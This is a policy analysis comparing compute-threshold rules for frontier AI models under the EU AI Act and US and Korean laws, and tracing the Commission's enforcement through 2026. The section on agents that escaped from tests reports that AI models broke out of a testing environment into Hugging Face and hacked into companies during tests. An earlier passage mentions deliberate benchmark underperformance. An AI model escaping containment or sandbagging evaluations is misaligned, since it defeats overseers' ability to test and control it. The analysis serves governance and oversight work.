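*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that Korea should drop its compute threshold and test deployed models instead. Testing would cover capable models trained with little compute and exempt weak models trained with a lot, but the results would come too late to give the authorities early notice.

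### Gaming, lobbying and litigation

A developer near a fixed compute threshold can stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and avoid the obligations. Heim and Koessler were not very worried by this, because using less compute generally produces a weaker and so less risky model. That is true for a given architecture and training method, but it is less reassuring if the developer can make up the difference through distillation, since neither American state law mentions the compute used to train the parent model.

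The EU's design instead rewards low test scores, and a company can deliberately underperform on a benchmark more easily than it can hide that it used ten thousand chips.

Discretion also gives companies and governments a reason to lobby regulators. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* reports a concern among legal scholars that undefined capability benchmarks could lead to uneven, politically influenced designations. Under a fixed trigger, they have to lobby while lawmakers are writing the rule, and the result applies to every company. A rule can change a great deal at that stage. Between passing New York's law and making the final amendment, lawmakers removed the distillation clause and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

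Companies also go to court over fixed thresholds. A platform that exceeds the Digital Services Act's user threshold cannot avoid designation by showing that it is safe, but Zalando still sued over how its users were counted and Amazon over the threshold itself. Under the AI Act, a provider could make both kinds of argument and also dispute how capable or risky its model is.

### Speed of updating

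Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. At that rate, it increases from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months. The higher threshold therefore delays the EU's problem of wrongly included models but does not remove it.

Korea can update its threshold fastest, because the figure is set by decree. California and New York need a new statute for each change. The Commission falls in between, because it can amend the EU threshold by delegated act. In the EU, rebuttal partly makes up for any delay, because a provider can point out that the frontier has moved even if the threshold has not. A Californian developer has to wait for the Legislature to change the threshold.

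Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, but Heim and Koessler also saw reasons to raise it, such as a better understanding of the models or a growing number of small firms above it. A fixed trigger can move in only one direction for all models, while the EU could raise its threshold and still designate efficient models below it.

### Companies instead of models

California and New York already tie their heavier duties to company size. An entity-based rule would go further and drop the model-level trigger.

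Many of these laws' requirements concern the company as a whole. A safety framework, measures to protect weights against theft and internal reporting channels cover all of a developer's models. Risks from internal use can arise before a company has released anything. Revenue also appears in audited accounts, whereas outsiders can usually only estimate compute.

However, revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build. Based on the cost figures Erben and colleagues gave the Commission, training a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP would have cost less than USD 120 million in 2026, which a start-up could raise from investors before selling anything. If its revenue were USD 40 million, it would face only the lighter duties in California and New York, while a large oil company would face the heavier ones as soon as its research team crossed 10^26 FLOP. The test also lags because it uses revenue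 from the previous calendar year. A company whose revenue rose from USD 100 million in 2026 to USD 3 billion in 2027 would keep the lighter duties until January 2028.

Spending on AI research would be a closer measure. New York's original test was of this kind, based on a developer's spending on training compute, but legislators replaced it with a revenue test. The AI Act has no company-size test for Article 55, so a start-up and a company the size of Google owe the same duties for the same model.

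### Three models under five laws

Suppose that in January 2027 three companies, each with annual revenue above USD 500 million, have a language model on sale in the EU, the United States and South Korea. The first model was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and matches the best models in the world. The second was trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and is well behind them. The third was trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and is among the leaders. The table includes the US order as if it were still in force.

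| | 5 × 10^24, at the frontier | 2 × 10^25, behind the frontier | 3 × 10^26, at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No notification required under the Guidelines; Commission can designate | Must notify; in the class unless the rebuttal succeeds | Must notify; rebuttal unlikely to succeed |
| US order of 2023 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| California | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, with the heavier duties |
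| New York | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, with the heavier duties |
| South Korea | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if its potential impact is wide enough |

The model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP places a burden on its provider only in the EU. If the provider rebuts the presumption, as the South Korean company in the earlier example probably would, the EU reaches the same result as the other four, but only after the provider has notified the Commission, submitted evidence and spent some months complying with Article 55.

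No fixed trigger covers the model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and only the EU can still bring it under its rules, by designation. New York's original distillation clause might have covered it if the company had trained it on a frontier model's outputs, depending on whose cost figures the state used. On Erben and colleagues' figures, its training compute would have cost less than USD 2 million in 2026, below the clause's USD 5 million threshold. The Commission's estimate of tens of millions of euros for 10^25 FLOP would put it above the threshold.

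All five laws can cover the model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, though they would treat it differently as it aged. By 2030 it will probably be far behind the frontier, but it will still be a "frontier model" under SB 53, because the definition depends only on how its developer trained it. In the EU, a provider that never contested the classification has no express right to a reassessment, so for an old model the presumption works much like a fixed trigger. Only South Korea's law, which requires state-of-the-art technology, could stop covering the model simply because better ones had appeared.

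## August 2025 to December 2026: what the Commission and providers have done

The Commission gained the power to classify models on 2 August 2025, a year before it could require companies to answer its questions. It spent that year talking to providers. Since August 2026 it has sent formal requests for information, and in December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing its first investigations. It has published very little about which models are in the systemic-risk class.

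### A year of talks

During the first year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission reports that the Office also received information from providers in this period, but gives no figures.

In a longer set of online answers, the European Commission separates straightforward duties, such as notification, from complex ones, such as the full set of measures in the Code of Practice. It expected providers to send notifications "without any further delay" but was ready to allow more time for the complex duties. A provider therefore could not use the relaxed first year as an excuse for notifying late.

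Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Refusing to sign the Code has no effect on classification, because Article 52 applies to every provider. Signing mostly affects which documents the AI Office receives. Signatories to the safety chapter commit to sending it a risk management framework and a report on each model, so the Office can learn of a signatory's model even without a notification. The Office depends more heavily on notifications to learn of models from companies that haven't signed the Code.

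By March 2026 an official at the Office was complaining that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including through the mandatory summary of training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). This is awkward for the regime because the larger providers are the most likely to have models in the stricter class.

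That spring, EU officials were also trying to get access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities worried them. According to Landauro's *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 11 May that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its model unprompted, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without yet discussing access. Regnier also said the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed once its enforcement powers started in August, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. Anthropic did offer access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports.

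### What the Commission's answers add on rebuttal

The Commission's online answers give a provider more room to contest its classification than the Guidelines do. The Commission "may take into account new information" that a provider sends after its notification. Its decision may also allow for uncertainty in the evidence and set conditions for a later reassessment.

This would help the South Korean company in the version of the example where it notified in May 2026 with a forecast too uncertain to succeed. It could send its real scores in November. If the Commission had already rejected the forecast, it might have promised in its decision to look again if the finished model scored below a stated level. Article 52(5) gives the company no right to a reassessment, but such a decision would.

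The Commission has discretion over both possibilities. But it links them to the provider's right to good administration under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so a company that sent clear new results and got no reply would have an argument in court. Advocate General Biondi took the stricter view, under the Digital Markets Act, that all rebuttal material must come with the notification. That view concerns what a company can insist on, and would not obviously stop the Commission from choosing to read late evidence.

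The Guidelines left it unclear whether a developer that reaches the frontier with less than 10^25 FLOP owed the Article 55 duties before any designation. The Commission says in its online answers that it does not expect providers below the threshold to notify or to comply with the safety and security obligations unless it has designated their model. This answer does not bind the Court of Justice, but it makes the Commission even less likely to fine a company that relies on it.

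The Commission says a provider can contest the classification if its model would present no systemic risk even without its safety measures. This test works well for filters, because the model can be assessed without them. It does not work for a developer that left advanced virology out of the training data, because no version of the model trained with that material exists. The Commission's answer to whether safety measures can take a model out of the systemic-risk class begins "Generally, no", which leaves a little room for such a case.

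### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act just before enforcement began. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, dates from 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It left Articles 51 and 52 unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text also shows no change to Article 91 (European Commission, *Article 91*), which lets the Commission demand documents and information from model providers.

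The law did change who supervises the products built on these models. Besides the models themselves, the AI Office now has exclusive power over most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and the courts.

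In some respects the Office's powers over these systems now go further than its powers over models.

| | General-purpose AI models | AI systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | The provider must answer | The company may decline a "simple request" but must not answer it falsely; it must answer a formal decision |
| Inspection of premises in the EU | No such power | Officials can enter, copy records, question staff and seal rooms |
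| Binding commitments | Yes, on measures against systemic risk | Yes |
| Daily penalties to force compliance | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Maximum fine | 3% of annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | 7% of annual turnover for prohibited practices, 3% for most other breaches, with fixed minimum ceilings |

A company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could face daily penalties of about EUR 2.7 million if it refused an inspection of its chatbot business. If it refused to hand over the training logs of the model behind the chatbot, the Commission could fine it once but could not impose daily penalties.

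The AI Office could arguably use an inspection of the chatbot to check the model. Article 75a limits the use of what officials find to "the purpose of this Regulation", which covers the whole AI Act, including Chapter V. On that wording, a spreadsheet of chip use found in a lawful inspection could become evidence in a dispute over classification. The company would reply that the inspection has to concern the system, so officials cannot use it to look for compute records. The point may have little practical effect, since inspections cover only premises in the Union and most of the largest training clusters are in the United States.

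The Omnibus made two smaller changes that affect model providers. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act. According to the recitals, formal approval is unnecessary because codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a provider complies with the law. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The Omnibus also added a paragraph to Article 64 that entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure.

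### The first requests for information

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. It asked about safety, security and how the companies train their models (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on their Article 55 duties, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. This suggests the AI Office has a working list of those providers, because it had to decide whom to ask. That list is probably much shorter than the full list of 30 or more recipients, since Epoch AI found only twelve developers worldwide with models above the threshold in mid-2025.

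Mätzler infers from the questions that the Office now assumes a provider has checked its models against the criteria for general-purpose AI and for systemic risk, drafted its documentation and appointed a representative. He also infers that the Office expects the provider to have signed the Code or found another way to meet the same duties. A provider that had never estimated its training compute would have struggled to answer the questions.

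Each request bore the title "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for AI systems, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, but Article 91, which covers models, makes no such exception. A provider "shall supply the information requested", and the Commission can fine it under Article 101 for not answering or for answering incorrectly. A model provider that ignored the August letter because of its title would therefore risk a fine.

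The Office also opened three channels for tips, which the European Commission announced with the start of enforcement. People who work with a provider can report suspected violations through a whistleblower tool. Businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider through a second channel. Everyone else can use a complaint tool, but it covers only the AI systems the Office supervises. An outside researcher who suspects that a company has trained a large model without notifying has no dedicated channel, and would have to write to the Office directly or persuade a member of the scientific panel to take up the matter.

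### Agents that escaped from tests

A second round of requests followed two incidents in the summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in a news report on Euronext. One official added that the Commission might need to follow up "more formally".

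The Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in autumn 2026, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. The AI Office had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews article. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President for technology, told a summit in Dublin that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

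In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response, according to Uuk, who cites the news site Rapporteur. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

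Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) pointed out that the Act may not cover these incidents, because they happened during testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. However, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

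Whether the exclusion for work before market placement applies depends largely on which models were involved. If they were later versions of a model already on sale in the EU, the Commission could treat them as the same model, and the exclusion would be hard to invoke. If they came from a new pre-training run that the company had not yet released, the companies would have a much better case. Article 2(8) also withholds the exclusion from testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, which does not cover an agent that reached the real world by leaving a closed environment accidentally.

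The answer would also be relevant to when the two-week notification period begins. If the Commission or the Court concludes that a provider has enforceable duties for an unreleased model it is still testing, the case for notifying before training becomes much stronger.

### What is public about the class

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The provision has applied since 2 August 2025 but sets no deadline. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the list or a count of notifications.

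| | Possible since | Public record in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | August 2025 | No count and no names |
| Rebuttals, and decisions on them | August 2025 | None reported |
| Designations | August 2025 | None reported |
| Qualified alerts from the scientific panel | June 2026, when the panel gained its members | None reported |
| List of systemic-risk models | August 2025 | Not found |
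| Formal requests for information | August 2026 | Sent to more than 30 companies |
| Formal investigations | August 2026 | In preparation, according to Bloomberg |

A provider could have sent a rebuttal and received an answer without a public announcement, because the Act does not require the Commission to publish individual decisions of this kind. A designation would be harder to keep private, since the model would have to go on the list. There may also have been few notifications so far, since providers of older models can wait until August 2027.

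The Commission has a partial defence for the missing list, but it does not justify having no list at all. A list drawn up now would contain some models released since August 2025 and omit older ones of similar power, which readers might then assume were safe. The Commission could prevent this by adding a note on the 2027 deadline. A list would also reveal that each listed model probably used more than 10^25 FLOP, which some companies treat as a secret. But the Commission could leave out unreleased models, and "more than 10^25" reveals very little about a model that everyone already knows to be at the frontier. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission names every designated platform and records withdrawals.

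The gap makes it harder for a company to prepare a rebuttal. The company has to show that its model falls short of "the most advanced", but it cannot see which models the Commission puts in that group or whether any earlier argument succeeded. Once a company wins a rebuttal, its competitors will not know what evidence was enough. Businesses that build products on a model also cannot tell whether its provider is subject to the Article 55 duties.

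Outsiders cannot check the Commission's work. A published list would show whether a well-known model was missing, and a count of rebuttals would show how often the threshold covers models that do not pose systemic risk. That count would be directly relevant to whether the Commission should raise the threshold, which it is reviewing. Publishing the number of notifications, rebuttals and rejections each year would not reveal any company's secrets.

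Members of the European Parliament could ask for those numbers. The Commission gave its figures on AI Office staff in reply to a question from one member, Piotr Müller. Anyone in the EU can also request documents under the EU's general law on public access, and can complain to the European Ombudsman if refused. The Commission would probably withhold the notifications themselves to protect commercial interests.

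### Checking what providers declare

In their November 2026 letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain criticised the Act's reliance on providers' own declarations. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the letter, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted the EU to check those declarations and the Commission to follow its information requests with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

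Classification relies heavily on self-declaration. The provider chooses how to estimate its compute, supplies the inputs, decides whether the result exceeds 10^25 FLOP and, if it does, notifies the Commission. If the result is below the threshold, the provider normally sends nothing, so the AI Office has no estimate to check.

Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 H100 chips for 27 days. At 50% utilisation the run takes about 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, and the company must notify. If it assumes 40%, the total is 9.2 × 10^24 and it does not notify. Both assumptions are within the usual range for language models. If utilisation was really 50%, the true figure would be 25% above the company's estimate, so the estimate would still be within the Commission's 30% margin. A cloud provider's invoice would confirm the number of chips and days but not the utilisation, which is in the company's logs.

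The AI Office could test the estimate by asking for the number of parameters and training tokens and calculating the total from the model's design. This would reveal a large understatement, but it would not settle a case this close, because Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, and the gap here is 1.25.

Companies at the frontier gain nothing from understating their models' training compute, because it is far above the threshold. They have more to gain from describing a release as built on an older pre-training run, because such products have until 2027 to comply. The Commission acknowledges in its online Q&A that deciding whether a release is a new model may require technical details that are not public.

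The Commission does not appear to have replied publicly to the letter. It still says it prefers to try dialogue before using its formal powers. The risk of a fine discourages companies from answering a request falsely, but it has little effect on companies the Office has not thought to ask.

The other constraint is the AI Office's capacity. The Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Checking one training run properly would mean going through logs, accounts and code. With more than 30 companies answering its August questions, the Office could do that for only a few of them at a time.

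One remedy under discussion is "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get much the same access as an employee to a provider's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, dated 27 November 2026, invited experts to an online AI Office workshop on the subject in January 2027. The Office wants advice on who should qualify as an evaluator, how long evaluators should stay, and when a company may redact or delay what they publish.

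Embedded evaluators could check test results far better than an official reading a report, and they might see an unreleased model long before its launch. The Office's examples of what they might see include training data, deployment logs and incident records but not compute records, though the list is open to additions. The workshop also concerns models already in the systemic-risk class. If a company undercounts its compute and never notifies, it would have no embedded evaluator to notice the error, so the Office would still depend on whistleblowers, outside estimates such as Epoch's, and its own decision to ask.
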